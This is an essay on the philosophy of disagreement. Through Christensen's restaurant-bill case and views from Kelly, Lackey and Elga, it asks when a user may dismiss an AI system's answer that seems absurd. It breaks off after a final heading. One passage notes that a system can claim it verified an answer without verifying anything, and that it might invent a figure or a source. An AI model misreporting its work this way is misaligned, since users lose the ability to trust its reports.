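# Dismissing an AI's answer because it seems obviously wrong

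## The restaurant bill and the question it raises about AI

The epistemology of disagreement is the branch of philosophy that studies how people should change their beliefs when they learn that someone else has reached a different answer to the same question. Philosophers began to work on it as a group only in this century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018). One of its puzzles now comes up in ordinary life. A person asks an AI system a kind of question that it gets right more often than they do, and the answer looks absurd. Does that justify rejecting it?

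Philosophers worked out many of the relevant arguments on a much smaller problem, a dinner bill. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagined five friends who agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them do the sum in their heads. He becomes highly confident that each share is $43, and she becomes highly confident that it is $45. They have eaten out together for years, and when their answers differed, each was right equally often. Tonight neither is especially tired or has had more wine than the other, and both felt as sure of the sum as usual. Christensen concludes that the first diner should lower his confidence in $43 and raise his confidence in $45 until he finds the two about equally likely. In *Disagreement as Evidence*, a later survey of the debate, Christensen reports that many people agree with him.

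In a second version of the case, the friend announces that each share is $450. If the shares are $43, the whole table owes about $215, so by her figure each diner would pay more than twice the entire bill. Christensen thinks the first diner need hardly lose any confidence in $43. He allows for a tiny adjustment because there is a slim chance that somebody ordered a very expensive bottle of wine unnoticed and that the diner also misread the total.

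The two cases differ in what the diner has to go on besides his own sum. Either diner might make a two-dollar mistake, and nothing in their shared history suggests whose it was this time. His feeling sure doesn't settle who is right, because she feels sure too. He could also have predicted, before anyone picked up the bill, that in any such dispute he would have convincing-looking reasoning behind his own figure. With $450, he also knows that one share cannot exceed the whole bill, which is much harder to get wrong than mental arithmetic. Even if he had miscalculated the tip and was several dollars out, $450 could not be right.

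### Peers, superiors and evidence of one's own mistakes

In the ordinary case, the friend is what philosophers call an epistemic peer. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) ties this notion to who you would expect to be right if the two of you disagreed about the matter. You count the other person as a peer if you think you would both be equally likely to be right, and as an epistemic superior if you think they would be more likely to be right.

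The "supposing that you disagree" matters more than it may seem to, because someone can be as accurate as I am in general and still be less likely to be right when we disagree on a particular point. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, I think Taylor is exactly as likely as I am to judge correctly whether the planet is warming, because she knows the same facts about the scientific consensus and respects it as much as I do. But I am also very confident that it is warming, so in the unlikely event that Taylor denied it, I would put the chance that I was right at 95%.

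Views on how much a disagreement should change someone's confidence form a spectrum. On conciliatory views, disagreement with a peer usually requires a large change, as in the case of $43 and $45, while on steadfast views it often does not. One attraction of steadfastness is that well-informed people disagree about free will, economics and religion, and conciliation seems to require anyone who knows this to give up their opinions on all three. In an interview with the philosophy site 3:16, Christensen traced the split to whether someone may dismiss a disagreement on the basis of the reasoning that led to their original opinion. Conciliationists tend to say no, while steadfasters tend to say yes, at least where that reasoning was good. The debate continues, and in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin recounts that critics have gone as far as writing an obituary for the conciliatory view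 before he defends it.

There is more reason to change your mind when the person who disagrees with you is more reliable than you are. In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor gives diagnosis A a 65% chance and diagnosis B a 35% chance, while a colleague gives A 35% and B 65%. The doctor knows from long experience that the colleague's reasoning is slightly more reliable. Christensen argues that the doctor should treat the patient for B, even though the doctor finds only the reasoning for A convincing. The patient would presumably want this too. Christensen also imagines a competent amateur who gets one figure for the bill while 17 experts in mental arithmetic all get another. He thinks it would be grossly irrational for the amateur to remain just as confident, even if the amateur happened to be right.

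It can be irrational for the amateur to stand by his sum even if it was correct, because he has two kinds of evidence to consider. The numbers printed on the bill are evidence about the correct sum. The experts' disagreement is, among other things, evidence about the amateur, since it raises the chance that he made a mistake. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, and it can matter even when it has no bearing on the subject itself. Suppose a doctor has just worked out a dose and then learns that she earlier took a drug that makes 99% of people err at exactly this task. She has learned nothing about pharmacology, but she must still get the dose checked before the patient takes it. This holds even if she is among the lucky 1%, because she has no way of telling that she is.

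Evidence of error can count against both sides of a disagreement. If my watch shows 4:10 and a friend's equally good watch shows 4:20, I have as much reason to doubt mine as hers, and the fact that I'm wearing mine doesn't change that. The hard question about absurd answers is whether the sense of absurdity gives a person reason to suspect the source more than themselves.

### What it is for an answer to seem absurd

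Answering that question requires a definition of absurdity that doesn't settle it in advance. Grundmann (2021), in *Preemptive Authority*, studies expert assertions that seem obviously false to a layperson, which he calls outrageous. His examples include a forecaster who predicts that it will rain potatoes in the Rhineland, a calculator that displays 2+2=5, and the extreme restaurant case in euros, where five people share a bill of €242 and one of them calculates that each owes €450.

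Disagreement alone is clearly too weak to define what these have in common, since nobody finds $45 outrageous. Requiring a big gap between the answer and one's own would cover €450 but not 5, which is only one away from 4, and many outrageous claims contain no numbers to measure a gap with. Requiring that the claim contradict a fundamental truth also fails. Denying that numbers exist would meet that requirement, but what five people owe for dinner isn't fundamental, because very little depends on it.

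Confident disbelief looks like a much better candidate. On this view, an answer is outrageous to someone who is highly confident that it is false. This covers every example on Grundmann's list. It also accounts for the fact, which the numerical gap obscures, that a diner can be only moderately sure that his share is €48 and yet extremely sure that it isn't €450. Grundmann still rejects this view, for two reasons.

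People can accept an answer that still seems outrageous to them, which is one reason to think that outrageousness is not the same as confident disbelief. Suppose a student in an introductory logic course finds an argument plainly invalid, but the instructor tells him that it is valid and that she has no time to explain. Grundmann thinks the student ought to take her word for it, and that if he does, he is confident that the argument is valid, not merely that she says it is. But it still looks invalid to him. If outrageousness were confident disbelief, it would have vanished when he accepted her verdict.

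The other reason comes from visual illusions. Someone who knows they are looking at an illusion believes the truth about what is in front of them, but the false appearance persists and their correct belief still feels wrong. So a person can find something outrageous even when they know it is true.

Grundmann therefore defines an outrageous judgment as one that gives a particular person, at a particular time, the strong impression that it is false. From here on, "apparent absurdity" has that meaning. The impression is an inclination to disbelieve, or a feeling of falsity, and a person can have it without actually disbelieving the judgment. It varies from person to person. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is outrageous to medical scientists but not to opponents of vaccination. It also varies over time. Einstein might have found the relativity of simultaneity outrageous before he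 discovered it. The impression may rest on excellent reasons, on reasons the person knows are misleading, or on no reasons at all, as perhaps with the logic student.

This definition makes apparent absurdity a fact about someone's psychology, which is the right place to start. If it required good grounds for thinking the answer false, absurdity would trivially justify disbelief. Because it doesn't, whether absurdity justifies disbelief is an open question, and the answer may differ between a diner looking at $450 and a first-year student looking at a proof.

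### When the friend is an AI system

An AI system could take the friend's place in this case. The diner photographs the bill and asks the system for his share. The system has a better record than he does on bills and sums of this kind. It returns $450 with no sign of doubt.

Such a system could plausibly count as an epistemic superior. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that some AI systems already qualify as epistemic authorities in particular domains, because they stand to their users roughly as experts stand to laypeople. Lange also argues that AI systems lack the signs, such as hesitation and self-contradiction, that reveal when human experts are out of their depth. That is too strong as a general claim, since current chatbots often hedge and show their working, but it fits the system in the example well enough. The diner could see whether his friend was drunk or joking,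 but he has no comparable way of judging the system.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, warn that one can hardly apply the usual marks of a peer, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, to an AI system without misdescribing it. The warning is fair if being a peer requires those traits, but Elga's definition depends only on who is more likely to be right if the two disagree, which one can judge even for a thermometer. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, make a similar argument in reply to a critic of the comparison between AI and experts. They argue that the comparison need only show that an AI system can be a source of epistemic authority, not that it is an expert.

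If the system is more reliable than the diner on the whole, what can he infer about the answer in front of him? Suppose they each answer the same 100 questions, and the system gets 90 right while he gets 80.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 76 | 14 |
| **System wrong** | 4 | 6 |

The ten-point lead comes entirely from questions that exactly one of them gets right, because all the others affect both scores equally. Where only one is right, the system is right 14 times and he is right 4 times. So the source with the better overall record is also, on average, more likely to be right when the two disagree. But the system's 90% record doesn't show where the absurd-looking answers fall. If they are all in the bottom row, he can dismiss every one and lose nothing. If most are among the 14, dismissing them discards much of what made the system worth consulting.

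The table also shows that "the system is wrong" and "my answer is right" are separate conclusions, though they are easy to confuse. The system is wrong on ten questions, and he is right on only four of those. The same difference can arise between equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two students, Janice and Danny, who often get different answers to their maths homework. When they differ, Janice is right 40% of the time, Danny is right 40% of the time, and both are wrong the remaining 20%. If Danny learns only that Janice's answer is wrong, the chance that his own is right rises to 40 out of 60, or two in three. Elga makes the corresponding point about a version of the restaurant case with answers of $28 and $280, where you are much surer that your friend's answer is wrong than that yours is right.

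The difference can matter a great deal in medicine. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. In their example, a well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to give none and monitor the patient closely. Neither has chosen a third option, a short course of blood thinners. Even if the doctor could show that the full dose was a mistake, that wouldn't show that monitoring was correct. Pozzi and colleagues complain that people in the debate too often overlook the possibility that both sides are wrong, or that both are partly right.

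There are three ways to respond to the $450 answer. A person who dismisses it continues to believe it is false, about as firmly as before. A person who suspends judgment neither believes nor disbelieves it, perhaps while looking for a way to check it. A person who accepts it comes to believe it, and can do so while it still looks absurd, like the logic student. These are all attitudes to this one answer, and someone who dismisses it may reasonably consult the same system about the next bill.

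A doctor can suspend judgment about whether surgery is best for her patient, but she must still either operate or not, and putting off the decision means not operating for now. This is partly why the medical literature describes the options a little differently. Pozzi and colleagues find three policies in it: defer to the system, overrule it, or ask another human doctor. Asking another doctor is a way to act on suspended judgment, if there is time and somebody to ask.

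Philosophers disagree about when a person may dismiss an answer because it seems absurd. On one view, someone with very strong grounds for believing that the share isn't $450 may dismiss the answer on those grounds, however reliable its source. A more demanding view, which grew out of the conciliatory side of the debate, requires reasons that don't depend on the person's own reasoning about the disputed question. On the strictest view, a recognised expert's verdict replaces a layperson's own reasons on the matter, so the layperson may reject it only for reasons from outside the expert's field, and never simply because it seems absurd.

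## The view that well-founded confidence is enough

Someone who gets the answer $450 from an AI system will probably conclude that the system has made a mistake simply because they are sure the answer is false. Stated this way, the inference seems to justify stubbornness, since cranks are sure of things too. Steadfast philosophers have tried to work out when the inference is reasonable, and their answers depend on what the person's confidence is based on.

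The best argument for the step is that it requires the diner to give up so little. A system that gets 999 bills in 1,000 right still gets one wrong, so he can reject this answer without denying the system's good record. To accept $450, he would have to give up either his reading of the total or the principle that a part can't exceed the whole. His trust in the system is based on memory, the few answers he has checked and what other people have told him, and he is less sure of any of these than he is that a share can't exceed the bill.

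Fakhri (2021), in *How to Stand Your Ground in the Face of Moral Disagreement*, turns this comparison into a rule. People must substantially revise a belief, or suspend judgment, only if their reasons for counting the other party as a peer are about as strong as their reasons for thinking that peer is mistaken. The reasons are usually about equally strong when the two answers are $46 and $44, but when they are $46 and $460, the reasons for suspecting a mistake are much stronger, even if nobody can tell where it happened. Fakhri wrote the rule for peers. People have more reason to trust a source with a better record than a peer's, but that record would have to be extraordinary to balance the reasons against an answer as extreme as $460.

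### Justified confidence and personal information

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance* (2008) that the force of a disagreement depends on the circumstances, particularly how much justified confidence a person has in the belief and what they know about their own epistemic situation. She contrasts this justificationist view with conformism and nonconformism, her names for roughly the conciliatory and steadfast views.

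According to Fakhri, Lackey requires a justified belief to come from a process that is in fact reliable, or that has some other suitable connection to the truth. Someone who is certain of a lottery number because he dreamt it does not have justified confidence.

In the clearest cases, a friend insists that 2+2 is 5, or says that nobody is sitting at the table when you can see someone there. Lackey and Ernest Sosa, another steadfast philosopher, discuss examples like these. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen worries a bit about trusting intuitions on such far-fetched cases, but he agrees that you may keep your belief.

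Lackey's explanation relies on personal information, which is what you know about your own state but can't know as well about the other person's. You know that you don't feel dizzy, that the pattern on the wall doesn't appear to be moving and that you have no memory of taking drugs or of a psychotic episode. You can't be nearly as sure that the same is true of your friend. Lackey had such malfunctions in mind, but Christensen extends "personal information" to cover sincerity. You also know that you aren't joking, lying for the thrill of it or running a psychological experiment on your friend, whereas she might be doing any of these without showing it.

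You have personal information in every disagreement, but it hardly helps in the ordinary case of $43 and $45. It matters much more when the friend denies that anyone is at the table, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose that each diner makes a mental arithmetic mistake on one bill in 100, and that one time in 10,000 a person is joking, drugged or otherwise not really answering the question. When the two figures differ, the first diner can rule out the joke and the drugs for himself but not for his friend, which raises the chance that the fault is hers from 50% to about 50.2%. Now suppose that they disagree about whether someone is at the table, which a sober and sincere person gets wrong only once in a million times. The same personal information now raises the chance that the fault is hers from 50% to about 99%.

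People who are justifiably very confident have usually used a method that seldom fails in ordinary ways. When two people seem to have used such a method and still disagree, the likely explanations are all strange, and people can often rule out strange faults in themselves. Lackey thinks these cases refute Independence, the principle that one must assess a disagreeing source without relying on one's own reasoning about the disputed question. Christensen thinks the principle is consistent with them.

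### When the answer itself counts against the source

Sosa defends a blunter form of the natural reaction. In a passage that Christensen quotes, he concludes that an opponent's procedure must be faulty if it has led to such a result. He concedes that he has no independent reason to think less of his opponent, and writes that "only based on our disagreement can I now demote him." Sosa calls this position Moore-like, after G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands. Moore thought he was surer of having hands than of any premise the sceptics could offer.

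People routinely reason this way about instruments, even though the reasoning looks circular. If an adult steps on a bathroom scale and it shows three kilograms, the reading itself is good evidence that the scale is broken, and nobody needs a separate test to see this.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, offers a theory of why this can be reasonable. Two peers study the same evidence, and one becomes 80% confident in a hypothesis while the other becomes 20% confident. On the equal weight view, a strongly conciliatory position that Elga defends, both should move to 50%. Kelly objects that this leaves out what the evidence supports. Suppose it supports 20%. Once the peers compare notes, they have the original evidence plus two new facts about what each concluded from it. These facts point in opposite directions, and the original evidence still counts against the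 hypothesis. So the peer who began at 20% should move up somewhat, but not to 50%. Kelly calls this the total evidence view.

Kelly's view is now more moderate than the one he started from. In *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) argued that disagreement gives no good reason to change one's original view, at least if one has scrutinised the evidence thoroughly. He now gives the example of a mathematician who finds a genuine proof and shows it to colleague after colleague, each of whom independently declares it unsound. Although her proof is sound, she would be unreasonable to stay practically certain of it. Even the first colleague's verdict should lower her confidence a little, because she cannot just assume that the mistake is his.

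The total evidence view easily explains why the diner can dismiss the friend's answer of $450. The diner knows that the whole bill is less than that, and this knowledge outweighs the friend's opinion so heavily that her opinion hardly counts. Kelly thinks the case is at least an embarrassment for the equal weight view. However strong the evidence that someone is a peer, they might still give an obviously absurd answer one evening, and it would be hard to believe that reason then required giving both answers equal weight.

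Kelly's account also applies quite easily to machines, because he treats other people's opinions as evidence, like the colour of litmus paper. He imagines a weather machine: when it is in a certain state, it rains the next day 70% of the time. If his peers forecast rain about as reliably, he sees no reason to give their forecasts a special power to override everything else he knows. So we can weigh an AI system's answers without first deciding whether it has beliefs.

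Fakhri can't see how Lackey's view differs from Kelly's in practice, although Lackey starts with how confident a person is entitled to be and what they know about themselves, while Kelly starts with what the evidence supports. Merely feeling sure doesn't help on either view.

### An AI that miscounts the people in a photograph

Suppose a user uploads a sharp photograph of three people on a park bench and asks an AI system how many people are in it. The system answers five. A defence of dismissing that answer, built mainly from Lackey's materials, might go like this:

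1. The user can see three people in plain view and is justified in being extremely confident that there are three.
2. Two parties who both count so few people by a highly reliable method almost never get different answers, so something unusual has very probably gone wrong on at least one side.
3. The user can rule out most of the unusual faults on their own side. They feel well, they are looking at the photograph they sent, and they have counted twice.
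4. The user cannot rule out the corresponding faults on the system's side.
5. So the fault very probably lies with the system.
6. People with justified confidence in a belief may keep it at about its original strength if the fault very probably lies with the other party.
7. So the user may dismiss the answer.

Kelly could skip the middle of this argument, because the photograph in front of the user shows three people and the system's answer isn't strong enough evidence to outweigh the photograph. Sosa could also skip the middle and infer the fault directly from the answer.

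The argument holds even though the system has a better overall record. A system could easily beat the user across 1,000 photographs because it is better at counting crowds, and still be no better at counting three people on a bench. The argument fails when the photograph shows a crowd. If the user counts 58 people and the system counts 61, premise 1 is false, and the user is in no better position than the diner with $43.

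Premise 4 has to be adapted, because an AI system can't be drunk. It might instead have processed a badly shrunken copy of the image or answered about a picture from earlier in the conversation. Premise 1 is also less certain than it would be for 2+2=4. Two more faces might be reflected in a window behind the bench, in which case the user was justified but wrong. Looking again takes a few seconds, so it makes sense even for a user who is entitled to dismiss the answer without looking.

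Kelly adds a qualification that matters for systems that give only an answer. If he has no idea how another person reached a view, he thinks it reasonable to treat that view and his own even-handedly until he learns more, as one would the readings of two sealed thermometers. This differs from the case of peers who have compared notes, since each has looked "underneath the hood" of the other's reasoning. In the bench example, the user's own evidence is strong enough that the qualification makes little difference. But if the user has only a fairly good argument for a claim in chemistry, they should take an unexplained contrary answer from a more reliable source much more seriously, because it may rest on something they have never heard of.

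### The lottery ticket

Christensen thinks someone can be extremely confident, with excellent reason, and still have to lower that confidence when someone disagrees. In his example, a lottery has a million tickets. Each ticket has three six-digit numbers, and their sum is the seven-digit number that goes into the draw. Your friend has a ticket, so you are 99.9999% confident that it lost. You add up the numbers in your head and find that the sum doesn't match the winning number in the newspaper. Then she adds them up and gets a match. As long as you can discount the possibility that she is joking, Christensen thinks your confidence should fall far below its original level.

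A rough calculation supports him. Suppose each of you gets such a sum wrong one time in 100. If the ticket won, a one in a million chance, then you added wrongly, a one in 100 chance. If the ticket lost, then your friend made a mistake, also a one in 100 chance, and happened to get the winning number, a chance of about one in a million. Each combination has a chance of about one in 100 million, so your confidence should drop to about 50%. The low chance of winning doesn't favor your answer, because a mistaken sum is just as unlikely to match the winning number.

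The assumption about joking matters a lot. If one friend in 1,000 would pretend to have won, then a joke is about 100,000 times likelier than a win you overlooked, and you can keep believing the ticket lost. The same goes for an AI system that reports a match in one of every 1,000 cases where there isn't one.

It isn't enough for an answer to seem self-evident, either. Christensen also imagines two people with savant abilities who can just "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime. Both are extremely accurate but not infallible. If a number looks prime to one and not to the other, each should lose confidence, even though the number still looks the same to them.

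Lackey has a reply to the lottery case, because her view relies on personal information as well as confidence. You have high justified confidence that the ticket lost, but your personal information doesn't favour your side. People don't notice their own slips when adding, so knowing that you are sober and sincere does very little to show that the slip was your friend's. Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, defends a moderate view on which "net resilience" determines when to stand firm. A belief is resilient, roughly, if new evidence would do little to shift it. You are very confident that the ticket lost, but that belief isn't resilient, since one credible report of a match can undo it. You are also very confident that a share can't exceed the bill, and that belief is resilient.

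Kelly doesn't rely on confidence either. In one of his examples, two people of equal ability add ten three-digit numbers in their heads as a third person reads them out. They get 5,863 and 5,883, and neither remembers the individual numbers. The two totals are their only evidence, so they should consider them equally likely. Suppose they then go through the written list together and, strangely, still disagree. Kelly thinks whoever has reasoned correctly may now be fairly confident. By the same logic, the obvious thing to do about the lottery ticket is to add up its numbers again on paper. He admits, though, that it is often unclear how his view applies to calculations.

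Besong argues in *Disagreeing with Confidence* that Lackey's view gives the wrong result on a strong reading, and that weaker readings leave it unclear when high justified confidence matters. The complaint about clarity seems fair, because Lackey's two conditions identify what is relevant but not how much of it is enough. Three people on a bench and a crowd of 60 are easy cases, but it is unclear how the conditions apply to 12 people at a party, some of them partly hidden behind others.

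### Keeping score by one's own sense of the obvious

Elga's objection is about repeatedly favouring your own side. You and a friend watch a long series of horse races, and you have no reason to think either of you is the better judge. Sometimes you see one horse win and she sees another. Suppose it is reasonable for you to be 70% confident that you are right each time. After 100 such disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times. If you treat the races as independent, you should be more than 99.99% confident that you were right in most of them, and so that you are the better judge, even though nobody has told you the result of any race.

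Elga finds this absurd, and thinks it would be just as absurd if you had in fact judged the races better. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping. It is like testing your colour vision by looking at several red walls, noting that each one looks red, and relying on the same vision to confirm that it is red.

A user can easily do this with an AI system. In the earlier example, a person gets 80 of 100 questions right and the system gets 90, with both right on 76 and both wrong on six. Suppose ten of the system's answers look absurd to the user, and seven of those ten are correct. The user keeps a log and scores each answer by what seems obvious to them, so they can only record an absurd-looking answer as an error. The log then lists ten mistakes by the system, although seven of them are really the user's. If the user settles all the other disagreements in the same way, they give themselves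 a score of 100. The system gets a point only where the two agree, which is on the 76 questions and any of the six where both made the same mistake. The user therefore gives it 82 at most, when its true score is 90. When the next absurd-looking answer arrives, the user will think they know from experience that the system gets such things wrong.

Kelly replies that his view doesn't have that consequence. Elga's argument assumes that you favour yourself by some fixed margin whenever you disagree, but the total evidence view includes no such policy. Sometimes the evidence favours the other person, and then you should conclude that you probably made the mistake. Kelly agrees with Elga that it would be wrong to give your opinion extra weight just because it is yours.

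But Kelly also thinks Elga's ban on bootstrapping is too strict. Suppose a fellow student seems sensible at the first meeting of a seminar. Over the semester you disagree with him often, his arguments strike you as flimsy, and his replies to objections seem weak. By the end you no longer consider him your peer. Your only grounds are your own judgments on the questions you disagree about, yet Kelly thinks this can be reasonable if the replies really were weak.

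Kelly suspects that Elga relies on something similar elsewhere. Elga allows that Ann need not count Beth as a peer on abortion, because they also disagree about souls, rights and many related questions. Kelly points out that Ann's conclusion would then depend on the order in which she learned things, even though she would end up with the same information either way. If she learned about the disagreements first, she could refuse to count Beth as a peer and keep her own views. If she first learned about the many moral questions on which they agree, she would accept Beth as a peer and could not reverse that when the disagreements emerged.

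Kelly makes a good case that people can sometimes learn from their disagreements who is reliable, but this doesn't help the user with the log very much. If seven of the ten answers were correct, on Kelly's view the user wasn't entitled to mark those seven wrong, but the user couldn't tell this from the log. Kelly concedes that when a dogmatic commitment keeps someone from appreciating good arguments, it might feel to them just like hearing bad ones.

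Christensen uses almanacs to describe a safer way to learn from repeated disagreement. In the example, you know that your almanac comes from a very reliable publisher and is right 98% of the time. Of the others in circulation, 99% are equally accurate, but 1% come from a hopeless publisher and are right only 1% of the time. A stranger's almanac contradicts yours on some fact. If the entries are simple yes-or-no claims and the books' mistakes are independent, your confidence in your almanac's answer should fall from 98% to about 60%. But if the stranger's almanac contradicts yours on the next 16 facts too, it is almost certainly one of the hopeless ones, and you can go back to trusting yours, even about the first fact. You don't have to assume that your almanac was right about any of the 17 facts, but you do have to know beforehand, on other grounds, that it isn't one of the hopeless ones.

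The user has that kind of assurance about their ability to count three people on a bench. They probably don't have it about tax law, and if the system has done better than they have on tax questions with known answers, a long run of disagreements should make them doubt themselves before they doubt the system. They could learn more by looking up some of the ten answers they marked as absurd. With seven of the ten correct, checking three at random would find at least one correct answer 119 times in 120.

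## The view that dismissal needs independent reasons

The user with the log settled each dispute by relying on their own opinion, which was one side of that dispute. Conciliationists such as Christensen rule this out with a principle called Independence, which requires people to assess a disagreeing source without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question.

The requirement of independent reasons is meant to block a particular kind of argument. In the ordinary restaurant case, the diner might argue, "She says $45. But the share is $43, so she has made a mistake, and I needn't worry about her answer, however good her record is." If the share really is $43, nothing in this argument is false, but anyone could use the same reasoning to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them. A person who knows no medicine could dismiss every doctor in the country this way, by counting each one's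 disagreement as a mistake.

Independence still lets you dismiss many opinions. If a friend is sure that she is the messiah, or that her son is the best violinist in his school, Christensen thinks you can discount her opinion because of what you already know about delusions and proud parents. If a child who is just learning arithmetic says the bill comes to $45, the diner might say "It's $43, so she's wrong", but his real reason for not worrying is what he knows about children's arithmetic.

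The diner may also use facts about the bill and about his own reasoning. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen imagines a friend who is bad at sums with sevens in them, and a bill that contains three sevens. The diner can discount her answer for that reason, even though he calculated his own answer from the same digits, as long as he doesn't assume that his calculation was correct.

### The common-sense check

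If someone asks the diner why he rejects $450, he will say that it's more than the whole bill. This looks like a violation of Independence, because it is also his reason for being sure that the share isn't $450. Christensen raises this problem himself and thinks that the diner has a better argument available, which goes roughly like this:

1. The diner's confidence that the share isn't $450 doesn't depend only on the sum that gave him $43. He has also made a common-sense check of the kind that children learn at school: he has compared the answer with the total.
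2. People get this comparison wrong far less often than they get mental arithmetic wrong.
3. His friend probably didn't make the comparison. She seems to have done the sum and announced the result.
4. So the best explanation of the disagreement is that she made a mistake in her sum and didn't catch it.

The second step does not favour the diner. He would also have rejected $450 if he had calculated it himself and then compared it with the total, because he trusts that comparison more than the calculation, no matter who did the calculation.

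The argument depends heavily on the third step, which is easy to overlook because it's so plausible in the restaurant case. The two people who can "see" whether a number is prime are in a different position, because each has an extremely reliable method but knows that the other used the same one. Neither can therefore cite the method's reliability as a reason for favouring themselves. Christensen can't think of a natural way to add something similar to the extreme case, because it's hard to imagine a method that is as reliable as the check and would have led the friend to $450.

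### Careful Checking

The common-sense check can't rule out $45, which is a possible share. But in a later case, which Christensen calls Careful Checking, the diner can apparently dismiss even that answer. He works out the share on paper, checks it, and then recalculates it in several ways on a calculator he has tested. He is alert throughout and gets $43 every time. Then his friend says she got $45. He saw her writing down numbers and pressing buttons, and she assures him that she went slowly, felt clear-headed and got the same answer repeatedly.

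Many people think that the diner needn't lose much confidence in his answer of $43, and Christensen largely agrees. Sosa and Lackey treat cases like this as evidence against Independence, since the diner's only reason to distrust his friend seems to be her answer.

Christensen replies by asking how the disagreement could have come about. When two people do a sum once in their heads and get different answers, one of them has almost certainly made an everyday slip. People don't notice such slips, so the diner can't rule out that he made it. But if each person repeats the sum on paper and on a calculator and keeps getting the same answer, a slip is extremely unlikely to explain the disagreement, because one of them would have had to go wrong with every method and get the same wrong figure each time. So if both of them did what they appear to have done, they should have agreed.

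Since they didn't agree, something odd has probably happened. One of them may have had a bizarre mental malfunction, or may be so exhausted or drunk that they checked without paying attention. One of them may be joking, lying for fun or, as Christensen suggests, making performance art. The diner's personal information did almost nothing to rule out an everyday slip, but it's very useful here because he can rule out most of these explanations for himself and not for his friend. For instance, he knows that he was paying attention, but he can't be nearly as sure that she was.

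The diner could have written this argument down before he saw the bill: "If I check my answer many times in different ways, and my friend seems to do the same, and we still disagree, something strange has happened to one of us. It's more likely to be her, because I can rule out more of the strange things in my own case." The argument would be the same if he had got $45 and she had got $43. Christensen thinks it respects Independence because it relies on facts about how the diner reasoned, but not on his having reached the right answer.

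The envelope also shows why the argument doesn't apply to politics or philosophy. To use it there, someone would have to write down beforehand that two people who think carefully about the minimum wage almost never disagree, which is false.

### An AI system in the friend's place

If an AI system takes the friend's place, the first two steps of the argument against $450 still hold, because comparing a share with a total is just as easy as before. The third step is much weaker. A pocket calculator doesn't compare a share with the bill, so a user who gets $450 from one can assume that it made no such check. But current AI systems often reason at length before they answer, and many can also run the sum as code. They may well compare the share with the total in the process, so the user can't simply assume that they didn't.

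The answer is itself some evidence that the system skipped the check, since comparing the answer with the total would normally have exposed a mistake this large. But the strength of this evidence depends on how often the system skips the check. Suppose one unchecked answer in 1,000 is absurdly high, and the check always catches such answers. Suppose also that on one bill in 100,000, a user wrongly thinks a correct answer exceeds the total, perhaps because they misread it. If the system skips the check on half of all bills, it gives an absurdly high answer on one bill in 2,000, so the system is about 50 times as likely as the user to have made the mistake. If it skips the check on only one bill in 100, the system and the user are equally likely to have made it.

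I find this result surprising for an answer as wild as $450, but the user can look at the bill again. If that reduces their own error rate to one in a million, the system is ten times as likely as they are to be at fault, even in the second case.

The wording of the answer matters too. If the system adds that $450 is more than the printed total because the wine is on a second slip, also in the photograph, then it has made the comparison, so the third step is false and the user should look for the second slip. A statement that the system has verified the answer is weaker evidence, because a system can produce it without verifying anything.

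Now suppose that the user has checked as carefully as the diner did in Careful Checking, and the system appears to have done so too. Something unusual has probably happened, but drunkenness and performance art are no longer likely explanations. The plausible ones look more like this:

| What may have happened | Whose side it is on | How the user could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The system took the wrong number from the bill | System | Ask which total it used |
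| The photograph didn't arrive, or arrived unreadable | System | Ask what the photograph shows |
| The system invented a figure or a source | System | Ask where it appears, and look there |
| The system followed instructions that the user can't see, or answered an earlier question | System | Ask again in a new conversation |
| The user mistyped the question or misread it | User | Read it again |
| The user doesn't know a technical sense of a word | User | Look up the definition |
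| The user lacks a relevant fact | User | Ask for the reason, and check it |

The user has good personal information about some of these. They know what they meant to ask and can see the bill, while the system has only the message and image that reached it. If the photograph failed to upload, the user still knows what was in it. Lackey's original examples of personal information, such as not feeling dizzy, don't give the user quite this advantage.

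But personal information doesn't help with the last two rows. Although people can usually tell that they aren't joking, they can't tell in the same way that they know every sense of a word, because they don't notice when they're missing one. Someone who reads that bananas are berries and strawberries aren't may be sober, attentive and sincere, and still be wrong to dismiss it, because botanists use "berry" in a technical sense. Rechecking the answer in one's head doesn't help either, because the same ignorance will make it seem absurd every time.

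So the asymmetry favours the user when the answer conflicts with something they can observe directly, the question contains no specialised terms, and the AI system shows no sign of having noticed the conflict. It favours the system when the answer seems absurd only because of what the user takes a word to mean or believes about an unfamiliar field. It also shifts towards the system if the system has pointed out the apparent absurdity and explained it.

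Both kinds of advantage can occur in a single case. In Pozzi and colleagues' blood clot example, the patient seems stable and tells the doctor about past bad experiences with blood thinners. The doctor may learn things from that conversation that the system can't process. But the system can compare the patient with many similar ones and may pick up patterns the doctor would miss. The doctor has an independent reason to discount the system's recommendation of a full dose if it overlooks what the patient said, but not if the dose merely seems wrong to her.

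Lange gives four grounds for withholding trust from an AI system that one otherwise recognises as an authority. The question may lie outside the area in which people have validated the system. There may be evidence of bias or recurring errors. A comparably reliable human or AI may disagree. Or the user may have reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. A user can assess the first three without an opinion about the disputed answer, so they fit Independence easily. The fourth is a more general version of the third step in the restaurant example and has the same weakness, because the user needs some grounds for thinking the system didn't consider the reason.

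Independent reasons can also mislead. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes an AI agent that examines a software library and correctly infers that it contains a security hole. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, without identifying an error. The argument for giving up the conclusion is that an agent should normally follow an evaluator with a good record if it can't tell when such warnings are mistaken. A user who received the same warning would have an independent reason to doubt the agent's report, even though the report is correct.

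### How much to set aside

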